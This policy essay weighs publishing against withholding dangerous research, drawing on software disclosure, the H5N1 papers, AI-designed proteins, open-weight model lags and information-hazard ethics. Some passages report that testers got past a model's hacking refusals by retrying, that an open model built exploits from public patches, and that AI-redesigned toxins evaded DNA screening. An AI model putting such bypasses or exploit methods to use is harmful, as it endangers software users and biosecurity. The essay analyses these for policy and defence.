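By January 2020, makers were fixing 97.7 per cent of Project Zero's reports within the 90-day deadline, according to team figures quoted by Security Magazine. Ninety days is therefore usually long enough, and Project Zero seldom has to publish an unfixed flaw, which limits the harm to users. This doesn't prove that the deadline caused the repairs, since a company may take any report from Google seriously.

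In 2020 Project Zero began waiting the full 90 days even when a patch arrived early, hoping for more thorough repairs. It added the extra 30 days in 2021. In July 2025 it started a trial in which it announces each report within about a week, naming the maker, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details.

Willis (2025), who works at Project Zero, says the trial is a response to delays between companies. A chip maker may have fixed its driver while the phone makers that use it haven't yet sent the fix to customers. An early announcement tells the phone makers that something is coming. Willis argues that it won't help attackers, because until the deadline Project Zero still withholds anything that would materially help them find the flaw. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change.

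Google competes with some of the companies whose flaws its team reveals, so it is not a neutral judge. Giving every company the same 90 days reduces this problem because Google can't time disclosures to suit its own business, though a rival can still complain that 90 days is too short.

### The bird-flu papers

In the early 2000s, editors of leading life-science journals agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish but said they couldn't capture it with lists or definitions. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee, advised the US government on such cases. In 2005 the board reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and concluded that the research should be published openly.

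Its hardest case came in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily among them. Until then, scientists hadn't known whether it could evolve to spread among mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

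The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions of the H5N1 research but omit details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and sent the journals a non-binding request to do so, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board had never asked for such cuts before, although US officials had earlier asked cryptographers to submit papers for review. More than 20 board members wrote in a published comment, quoted in The Scientist, that the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits.

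Flu researchers and health officials needed the details that would be cut to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. The journals were prepared to cut the papers only if the government found a way to get the full versions to those people. The government began work on a secure access system but had not found a workable one by the end of March 2012.

Leading flu researchers had paused such experiments, and participants at a February meeting at the World Health Organization had supported publication. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that the board's chairman was said to be disappointed.

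### The board's reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives each side's reasons. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't directly enable an attack in the near future, partly because the modified viruses didn't appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance, and that withholding them might damage the international cooperation on which flu monitoring depends. The minority believed someone could misuse Fouchier's data immediately. They doubted health officials would benefit soon, because existing surveillance couldn't detect such a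 virus before it spread.

Eighteen experts had read the same papers and heard the same classified briefing, but six of them reached the opposite conclusion from the other twelve. In a report that November, the board acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". The experts also had to choose between two poor options. They could support full publication or, because there was no system for secure access, withhold the details even from people who could use them for protection. Both the majority and the minority called for a way to share sensitive results selectively.

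Withholding one paper might have achieved less than it seemed. *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre, reports Fouchier's remark that both teams were shocked to learn they had found some of the same mutations. This was partly a case of independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same thing without access to the withheld work.

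NIH accepted the board's new advice on 20 April. The Dutch government was still using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting the revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's study in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, in a free issue devoted to the virus.

Later that year the board tried to say which H5N1 results might need special handling. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four attributes:

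- The research produces a strain that could do substantial harm, for example because it spreads more easily.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- Misuse would take little extra information and only skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

The board suggested that a delay might last until countermeasures were tested and widely available. It didn't say whether a study had to have all four attributes, and warned that a single attribute might sometimes be decisive. The list gives reviewers the right things to discuss, but not a test that would have settled the vote on Fouchier's paper.

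### From papers to funding

The dispute led to rules about experiments more than about papers. The viruses already existed by the time the board saw the manuscripts, and it concluded that such problems should be identified early in a project. On the first day of the board's March meeting, the government issued a policy on federally funded research with 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Officials could respond to a risky project by classifying it or ending its funding (Aftergood, 2012, *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research*). Rules for the institutions doing the research followed in September 2014 (The Scientist, *Dangerous Research Regs Released*), and the government issued further policies in 2017 and 2024.

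The stricter *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all of these on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. An independent body of officials and experts must review any project that might produce such a result, normally within 90 days, before an agency can fund it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

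The policy requires much less of people who publish. Journals "should consider" special review for risky papers, and if a journal asks, researchers must describe the precautions they took. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy doesn't list what that includes. ASPR (2026), the US health department's emergency-preparedness office, says in its summary of the policy that the government doesn't intend to impede publication. The ban also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new agents by computer, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. A White House group will monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

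Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work continues until the new system is in place. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation worry about the policy's vague wording. Their concern is reasonable, because the policy prohibits research with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome but allows research that "could potentially" have one if reviewers approve, and two competent reviewers could easily classify the same experiment differently.

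The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories of research are broad enough to weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. For now, the ban doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. An equivalent policy for frontier AI would not cover most of the research, because companies fund it themselves.

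### AI-designed proteins and a neutral custodian

In 2025, researchers studying the screening of DNA orders found a way to share sensitive details selectively, which the government had failed to do in 2012. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, many of which use software to check whether an order could produce a dangerous protein. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether this software would recognise hazardous proteins that AI had redesigned.

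The screening software did not reliably catch the variants. The researchers generated more than 75,000 of them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that they worked with four DNA companies to test and repair the screening. After the repair, the software caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. Donlon, writing for the engineering site GlobalSpec, reports the team's caution that the variants were computer predictions, so nobody knows how the proteins would behave in reality. The 3 per cent that the software missed therefore does not show how many working toxins a criminal could order.

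The process resembled coordinated disclosure but took much longer. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), the researchers showed early results in October 2023 to Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, who told them they probably didn't want to distribute the paper. *Science* published the final study two years later, after the companies had installed the fix.

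Some of the people the team consulted wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some wanted restraint. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team resolved this by publishing the paper but putting sensitive data and methods under tiered access. Researchers apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that controls who may see the more hazardous material. IBBIS launched in February 2024, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which describes it as a long-term home for an international screening tool. IBBIS is not fully independent of the study, because Alexanian worked there. But it sells neither AI models nor DNA, so it has less reason than Microsoft or a DNA company to favour some applicants over others.

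A repair protects only the customers of companies that install it. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* described most DNA screening as voluntary and uneven. On 5 November the White House issued a policy requiring federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers whose screening software NIST has verified. NIST will write the technical standards and will itself try to defeat the software. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027 but leaves out privately funded buyers. NTI, a non-profit, wants Congress to close that gap.

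Any such standard will need regular revision. In July 2026, many of the same researchers published a follow-up on the limits of screening by sequence.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

When these arrangements worked, they relied on some combination of four conditions: someone could fix the problem, the discoverer knew whom to tell, the delay had a limit, and a trusted party could hold any details that had to stay secret. The table compares the three cases with an AI method, such as a training technique that makes models much better at hacking, and with the weights of a model that has dangerous abilities.

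| What somebody might publish | Who can fix the problem? | Who receives the report? | What limits the delay? | Who keeps the details? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | The maker | The maker or a coordinating body | A deadline, often 90 days | The researcher, until publication |
| The H5N1 papers | Nobody quickly: countermeasures were inadequate | A US advisory board, after the experiments | Nothing fixed | Nobody: the government found no secure system |
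| The protein-screening study | Makers and users of screening software | The same companies | No fixed date: publication followed the repair | IBBIS |
| An AI method | Usually many separate organisations | No agreed recipient | Nothing agreed | The developer |
| Model weights | The developer before release; afterwards, only those who can block particular harms | Government testers, for some companies | Nothing agreed | The developer |

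Coordinated disclosure works well for flaws in an AI model that the developer runs on its own servers. Someone who finds a way around the model's safeguards can report it privately, and the developer can then change the safeguards for every user at once. It also works well for flaws that an AI model finds in other people's software, because the software's maker can fix them. It works poorly for models whose weights have been published, because the developer can't repair other people's copies.

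A dangerous ability in a model is harder to deal with because no single company can patch everything the model might attack. The protein study suggests a partial answer, which is to repair the screening software when the AI design tools are already public, as the researchers did. This works when many kinds of misuse have to pass through a few companies, as orders for DNA do. Anthropic tried something similar when it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could repair their own software, but it could reach only a fraction of those at risk.

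If a developer set a 90-day deadline for publishing a method but nobody worked on a defence, the developer would face the same decision when the deadline arrived. Waiting until countermeasures exist, as the biosecurity board suggested, avoids that problem, but the method could stay secret permanently if nobody has the job of building them. Waiting can also become pointless if someone else reproduces the work first, as the students did with GPT-2.

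The neutral custodian is probably the easiest part to copy. A method or a sensitive dataset may fit in a few files, and relatively few researchers need it, so an organisation like IBBIS could review each request. A frontier model's weights are far more valuable and attractive to thieves, and running them takes expensive computers. A custodian could keep the weights and let approved researchers query the model without downloading it, but it would need money, strong security and the developer's consent.

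## Does publishing an advance help attackers or defenders more?

A published advance reaches both people who would misuse it and people who could guard against the misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge which group gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it soon after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, when people on both sides of that dispute were borrowing arguments from computer security. Their framework covers only security and leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and the other benefits of open research, so a paper could do badly on their test and still be worth publishing.

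### What attackers and defenders gain

Publishing an advance adds little danger if attackers would have learned of it anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by hearing about it from another attacker. It also adds little if they can't use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without expensive equipment or years of training. Defensive research can help attackers too, since a forger can study a detector's design to learn what to avoid.

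Publishing an advance most helps attackers of middling ability, because more capable attackers don't need the paper and less capable ones can't apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in it depends on what the developer publishes. An original insight mainly helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who can't afford the training.

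For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe again ask whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They then add three questions:

- How many more people would work on a defence because of the publication?
- Does an effective defence exist?
- How hard is it to get the defence to everyone who needs it?

The answer varies greatly between fields. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Uranium enrichment is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

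### Why AI might differ from software

Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers, because patches are usually quick, complete and easy to distribute. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects defenders less.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse more often exploits the way people interact. Criminals had recently used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch.

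Automatic detection helps defenders less than it might seem. Grover's developers found that when they removed the fake news articles their detector could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Even with a good detector of fake voices, a phone company might have to monitor private calls and tolerate false alarms. Defenders are also sometimes large technology companies whose many AI researchers are likely to make the same discovery without reading about it.

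Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

### Objections to the framework

One objection is that software is no longer such a favourable comparison. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how language models perform in vulnerability research, cites evidence that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of a large organisation's machines. AI also makes that delay more dangerous. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) describes how GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, worked backwards from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

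In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, argues that it has become more important for everyone to patch at the same time, because language models make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement. This weakens the claim that software defenders can move quickly, though it doesn't make AI research safer to publish. By 2026, hacking had also become one of the main worries about AI.

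The 2026 essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* objects to the idea of a single offense-defense balance. In its main example, a country builds impenetrable walls against a hostile neighbour. Another neighbour has contagious biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back. The walls remove that fear, so a defensive measure makes an attack more likely.

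Publication can have similarly uneven effects. For example, it may help a bank that patches overnight but expose a hospital that patches once a year. Shevlane and Dafoe partly anticipate this by telling researchers to consider the whole population of attackers and to compare different ways of releasing the same work. The objection is stronger against general claims, such as the claim that AI favours attackers, than against a judgement about one paper.

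Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the argument, often made by researchers, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasons this way, everything gets published, so Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they'd want the whole field to make.

That is the right question for someone writing a rule for the field, but it is less suitable for a company acting alone. If a rival will publish in three months regardless, withholding delays publication by only three months, even if it would be much better for everyone to hold back. But the company has a motive to exaggerate how close its rivals are, so it should have evidence for its estimate.

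The framework also has no weights for its factors, so a reader who answers every question may still not know whether to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that measuring and weighing the factors needs much more work.

### A worked illustration

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how some of these factors trade off. It is not an estimate for any real advance.

Suppose a developer publishes a dangerous advance. Attackers have it at once, and defences are ready after D months. If the developer instead withholds it and warns some defenders privately, fewer people work on the problem, so defences take E months, where E is greater than D. Attackers rediscover the advance after T months. Each month that attackers have the advance before defences are ready causes harm h. Withholding also deprives the public of a benefit b for each month until rediscovery.

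- Publishing costs hD.
- Withholding costs h × (E − T) + bT. If T is later than E, the first part is zero, because defences are ready before attackers are.

Let D be 6 months and E be 12.

| Months to rediscovery (T) | Monthly benefit lost (b) | Cost of publishing | Cost of withholding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 6h | 0 | Withholding |
| 3 | 0 | 6h | 9h | Publishing |
| 18 | 0.5h | 6h | 9h | Publishing |

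If attackers take 18 months to rediscover the advance and withholding it loses no benefit, the defenders finish six months before the attackers and nobody is harmed. If rediscovery takes only three months, the attackers have the advance for nine months before the smaller group of defenders is ready, which is worse than publishing. In the last row, nobody suffers an attack, but the public goes without something useful for a year and a half, which is a greater loss than the attacks would have caused.

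If b is zero, withholding does less harm than publishing whenever T is longer than E − D, the extra time that private defence takes compared with public defence. Here that break-even point is six months. Suppose installing any defence takes six months longer than expected, so that D is 12 and E is 18. The break-even point is still six months, but the harm from publishing rises to 12h, so the decision matters more.

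When one company can fix the problem on its own, a private warning may work almost as fast as a public one. E is then close to D, and withholding does less harm even if others soon make the same discovery. Software flaws are usually like this, which is why researchers tell the maker first.

Once the lost benefit is counted, withholding can be worse than publishing when the rediscovery time T is too long, as well as when it is too short. If b is a quarter of h, withholding is better only when T is between 8 and 24 months. If b is half of h, withholding is never better, and the two are equal only when T is 12 months.

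The upper limit arises because the developer in the model stays silent even after defences are ready. If it published in month 12, the loss in the table's last row would fall from 9h to 6h, the same as for publishing at once. A developer that withholds something useful should therefore decide in advance when to publish it, as security researchers do when they set patch deadlines.

Using an average for T can also mislead. Suppose T is equally likely to be 3 or 18 months and b is zero. Withholding then causes harm of either 0 or 9h, so the expected harm is 4.5h. Putting the average T of 10.5 months into the formula gives 1.5h, a third of the true figure, because finishing very early doesn't make up for finishing late.

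### When no defence exists

If no defence will ever be ready, D and E are undefined, and the choices can only be compared over a fixed period. Over five years, publishing leads to 60h of harm. Withholding leads to 42h if rediscovery takes 18 months and 57h if it takes three months, assuming no lost benefit. Withholding now does less harm even with the short delay, because publishing can't make a defence arrive sooner if none is ever coming.

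In general, withholding an advance for T months reduces net harm by (h − b) × T, where h is the monthly harm from publishing it and b is the monthly benefit. This is worthwhile whenever h exceeds b, but it only postpones the harm. After T months, attackers have the advance and the world is no better protected than it was on the first day.

People can sometimes use the delay to replace a vulnerable system or limit the damage an attack would do. These measures are a kind of defence, so the original model applies again, with a large E. A small group that has searched privately for a defence and failed also can't be sure that none exists, because a much larger group might find one. The main security argument for publishing is that it recruits this larger group.

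### How long before others catch up?

T is the input with the best evidence, much of it from models with public weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a given score on a general index of ability and a major open-weight model with that score becoming available. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed.

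Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's own index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three in an earlier Epoch estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and might prefer a small gap, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

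*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, suggests these averages understate the lag. It puts open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. A likely explanation is that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. However, companies that run the private tests often access open models through outside hosting services, which can degrade their performance and exaggerate the gap.

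Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than they do in general ability by Raschka's and Epoch's figures, and the hacking lag matters more for misuse. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability, but in a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models.

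AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Removing the remaining safeguards is not difficult. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the two models, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. An attempted attack on a simulated network cost about $1.19 with that model and $85 with the closed models of similar or greater ability.

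These lags describe the past, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the sudden jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out less than five months after Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public model of the Mythos class, and Kimi scored higher on the index of general ability that Raschka used. But that index doesn't measure hacking, which Moonshot had tried to limit in Kimi.

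The lag is also an imperfect substitute for T. It starts when a company releases a closed model, which the company may have had for months, as Raschka notes. It ends when a rival publishes weights, the kind of event that Shevlane and Dafoe exclude. That date is the relevant one for a criminal who can't afford to train a model, but a government with its own laboratory may have a comparable model sooner.

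### Models and methods that developers kept back

Rivals can try out a model that is on sale, but they get much less help with one its developer has withheld. Two students published a close equivalent of GPT-2 after about six months, although OpenAI had described its method. GPT-3 took longer to replicate. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traces how the ability to build such models spread after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but not the weights, in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta was the first to complete a deliberate replication and offer the weights to other researchers, after 23 months.

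The main obstacle was money, followed by finding skilled staff. The final training run cost OpenAI an estimated $12 million, while Meta spent about $1.7 million using better chips and other people's published work. Neither obstacle would stop others from using a short mathematical argument.

The study also estimates that GPT-3 would have remained unique for six months if OpenAI had published nothing, with a 90 per cent range of 1 to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement about something that never happened, and the range includes both values of T in the illustration, which gave opposite answers.

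Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up its imitators more than any other factor the study identified. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, and the main thing they lacked was knowledge of how useful such a model would be. A developer that withholds a method but announces the result may therefore shorten T considerably. Saying nothing would protect the advance for longer, but most defenders would then not know they had anything to prepare for.

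Short publication delays can still slow the spread of powerful models. The study estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, both partly to delay wide access. It concludes that both delays probably had a significant effect, but doesn't quantify it.

### Finding the same flaw twice

Some advances are single discoveries, such as a flaw in a widely used program. Before AI, these could stay secret for a long time. *SoK* cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7 per cent of privately held, unpatched flaws each year. At that rate, half would still be secret after almost 12 years, and withholding would nearly always be safe. But the rate varies between flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of two web browsers, found that people rediscover severe flaws more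 often than other flaws, so withholding is less safe for the most dangerous ones. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes discovery times with a "fat tail", meaning that a few flaws stay hidden for much longer than the rest.

AI appears to have shortened these times. Bagnall reported in May 2026 that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba were reaching its developers more than once. Willy Tarreau, the lead developer of the networking program HAProxy, said that different people were now reporting the same bugs to the Linux kernel's security list every day, which had never happened before (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also separately found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026.

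These reports aren't directly comparable with the older estimate. Flaws that people report to a maker probably include many that are easy to find, while someone hoarding a flaw for an attack may choose one that is hard to find. Still, an increase from almost no duplicates to daily ones is too large to dismiss.

Flaws that are harder to find may remain secret for longer. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether three other models could find six flaws that Anthropic had linked to Mythos Preview. They made the task much easier by giving each model the right file, then let it try three times. The best model, GPT-5.5, found three of the six, one of them while looking for another. No model found the other three. The models usually settled too early on another plausible bug in the same file. Anthropic had used a larger search with many more attempts,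 so a determined rival might do better than this test suggests. The models of late 2026 are also stronger.

### What nobody can estimate well

The monthly harm, h, is very uncertain. If the lost benefit, b, is zero, the harm from each choice is a multiple of h, so the same choice does less harm whether h is large or small. Otherwise, the decision depends on how b compares with h.

Even after a wave of attacks, the harm is hard to measure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a run of critical software flaws that some people took as the moment AI's cyber risks became real. Lambert points to a suspected theft of billions from a cryptocurrency exchange, but notes that the industry has a long history of such thefts and is a poor guide to whether AI is causing new harm. Estimating harm before publication is even harder, particularly for an advance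 with a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Several months without one would be poor evidence that the chance was zero.

The lost benefit, b, is spread over many people, most of whom never learn what they missed. A developer that withholds a model's weights can reduce this loss by selling access to the model, which gives customers much of its use. Developers often have nothing comparable to sell when they withhold a method or a discovery.

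The difference between E and D may be the hardest input to estimate, because a developer either publishes or withholds, so only one of the two defence times can be observed. For example, the team that tested DNA screening against AI-designed proteins worked privately for about two years before publishing. Nobody knows whether publishing in 2023 would have produced the repair in six months, or whether the repair would still have taken two years while the method was public.

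## What are the moral arguments for withholding and for publishing?

Moral questions would remain even with exact figures for the harm from publishing and the benefit lost by withholding. A published model may benefit some people while helping criminals attack a hospital that others rely on, and the company that built it may have no right to decide for either group. An early declaration of AI ethics supports both publishing and withholding.

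### The Montréal Declaration

The prudence principle of the Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) calls for restricting public access to an algorithm when its misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. The Declaration's democratic participation principle calls for AI research to remain open and accessible to all. The Declaration grew out of a public consultation in which, according to the university, more than 500 citizens, experts and others took part in 15 workshops over three months.

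The drafters expected their principles to conflict. They ranked none above another and asked readers to let each one limit the others. On that reading, research stays open by default, and the exception applies only when misuse is both dangerous and very likely. The Declaration has a similar exception for software that public authorities use to make decisions. Everyone should be able to see the code unless its misuse would carry a high risk of serious danger, and even then the relevant authorities should always be able to inspect it.

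This is a sensible compromise, but it has gaps. The exception wouldn't cover an advance with a 1 per cent chance of helping someone start a pandemic, because misuse wouldn't be highly probable, though most people would think hard before publishing it. The exception is for algorithms, which the Declaration defines as methods of solving a problem, and it's unclear whether that includes a trained model's weights. The Declaration also doesn't name anyone to judge how probable misuse is.

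### Beliefs behind the disagreement

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, took these two principles as their starting point and asked why AI researchers disagree about how openly to publish work that could be misused. They mention the dispute over GPT-2 only to show how controversial the question can become. Some people value openness so highly that they would reject any restriction. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most disputes had more to do with three kinds of belief:

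- **Risks.** Some people mainly fear misuse. Others mainly fear that secrecy will leave a few rich companies and countries in control of AI.
- **Efficacy.** Restriction may be futile if another group will release the same thing, or it may give defenders useful time.
- **Future needs.** If far more dangerous systems are coming soon, it makes sense to practise restraint on a fairly harmless one.

This was a hypothesis, not a survey result, but it's useful because evidence can change beliefs more easily than values. Events have largely settled the disagreement about future needs, since models were breaking into hardened test networks seven years after GPT-2. The disagreement about efficacy is mostly about how long rediscovery and defence take, which people can at least try to estimate. Beliefs about risks are harder to reconcile because they involve comparing what criminals might do with a published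 advance to what powerful institutions might do with a secret one.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that researchers seldom publish everything and already choose how much to release, when, and to whom, often for practical or commercial reasons. So a researcher who objects to one restriction may already accept several others.

### Keeping the choice open

A developer who withholds an advance can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. Waiting is therefore the better choice if the two options look about equally good and better evidence is on the way. So uncertainty is a reason for caution even when the developer has no particular reason to expect the worst.

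Delay can also do permanent harm, however. If an advance would speed up the search for a drug, some patients will die while the developer decides. Keeping the choice open is useful only if the developer might learn something that changes the decision. OpenAI at least had outsiders study GPT-2 during the nine months in which it held back the full model. A company that runs no tests, consults nobody and helps no one to build a defence will know little more at the end of the delay than it did at the start. Irreversibility is therefore a poor argument for indefinite silence, though it is a good one for a delay that the developer uses to do this work.

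### Responsibility for foreseeable misuse

A chemist who posts a recipe for nerve gas bears some responsibility if somebody follows it. The Montréal Declaration applies a similar idea to AI. It asks everyone involved in development to anticipate harmful consequences as far as possible and take steps to avoid them.

Some researchers anticipate the harm and then do little about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents that carry out hacking attacks and found that 31 of them, or 57 per cent, acknowledged that the work could be misused. Of those 31, 48 per cent reported no countermeasure and 77 per cent reported no concrete one. These researchers can hardly say that misuse was unforeseeable. However, 43 per cent of all the papers came without code, so some researchers may have taken precautions without mentioning them.

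One objection is that the attacker chooses freely and deserves the blame, and that holding scientists responsible for every foreseeable use of their work would prevent most chemistry research. But two people can share responsibility for one harm, and the researcher's share plausibly depends on how likely the misuse was and how much the paper contributed to it. Someone who publishes a working attack on software that hospitals still run would probably bear more responsibility than someone who publishes a general training method.

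Researchers may also be partly responsible for harm they could have prevented by speaking up, for example if they keep quiet about a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. So the argument from responsibility implies that researchers have a duty to investigate the likely consequences and act on what they find, but it doesn't always favour withholding.

### True information that does harm

Most people assume that spreading the truth is good. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, notes that societies nevertheless accept many exceptions. Courts keep some facts from jurors, elections hide how each person voted, and medical researchers don't tell patients who is taking the placebo. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when the spread, or possible spread, of true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the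 types that Bostrom describes are relevant to AI:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop without the details. Merely learning that a nuclear bomb is possible could encourage a country to try to build one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public. An attacker has countless options, and a warning about the most dangerous ones narrows the search.

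These distinctions undermine two common defences of publication, that the developer left out the method and that everything in the paper was already public. The result alone can be an idea hazard, and a good summary of public information can be an attention hazard.

The concept of an information hazard can't settle what to publish, and Bostrom didn't intend it to. His paper lists harms without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of information. Almost any useful fact could help somebody do harm, so calling an advance an information hazard isn't enough to justify withholding it.

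Secrecy can also attract the attention it is meant to avoid. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Anthropic and OpenAI ran a similar risk in December 2026 when they announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography but would not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

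If a secret will eventually leak, it may be better to ask whether to make the discovery at all. Bostrom suggests that a country far ahead in military technology might be safer if it developed new weapons more slowly, since its enemies would eventually copy them. Whittlestone and Ovadya likewise favour assessing risks at the start of a project. They acknowledge this is difficult in AI, where much research produces general abilities with many uses.

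### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several groups have made the same dangerous discovery, and each will publish it only if it believes publication would benefit the world. Most judge correctly that it wouldn't, but one group overestimates the benefits and publishes, so the discovery becomes public despite the others' caution. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare this to an auction, where the winner tends to be the person who most overestimated the item's value. An honest mistake can cause this even if no group is selfish or reckless.

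If publishing would do harm and each of N groups independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10 per cent, that probability is 10 per cent with one group, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten.

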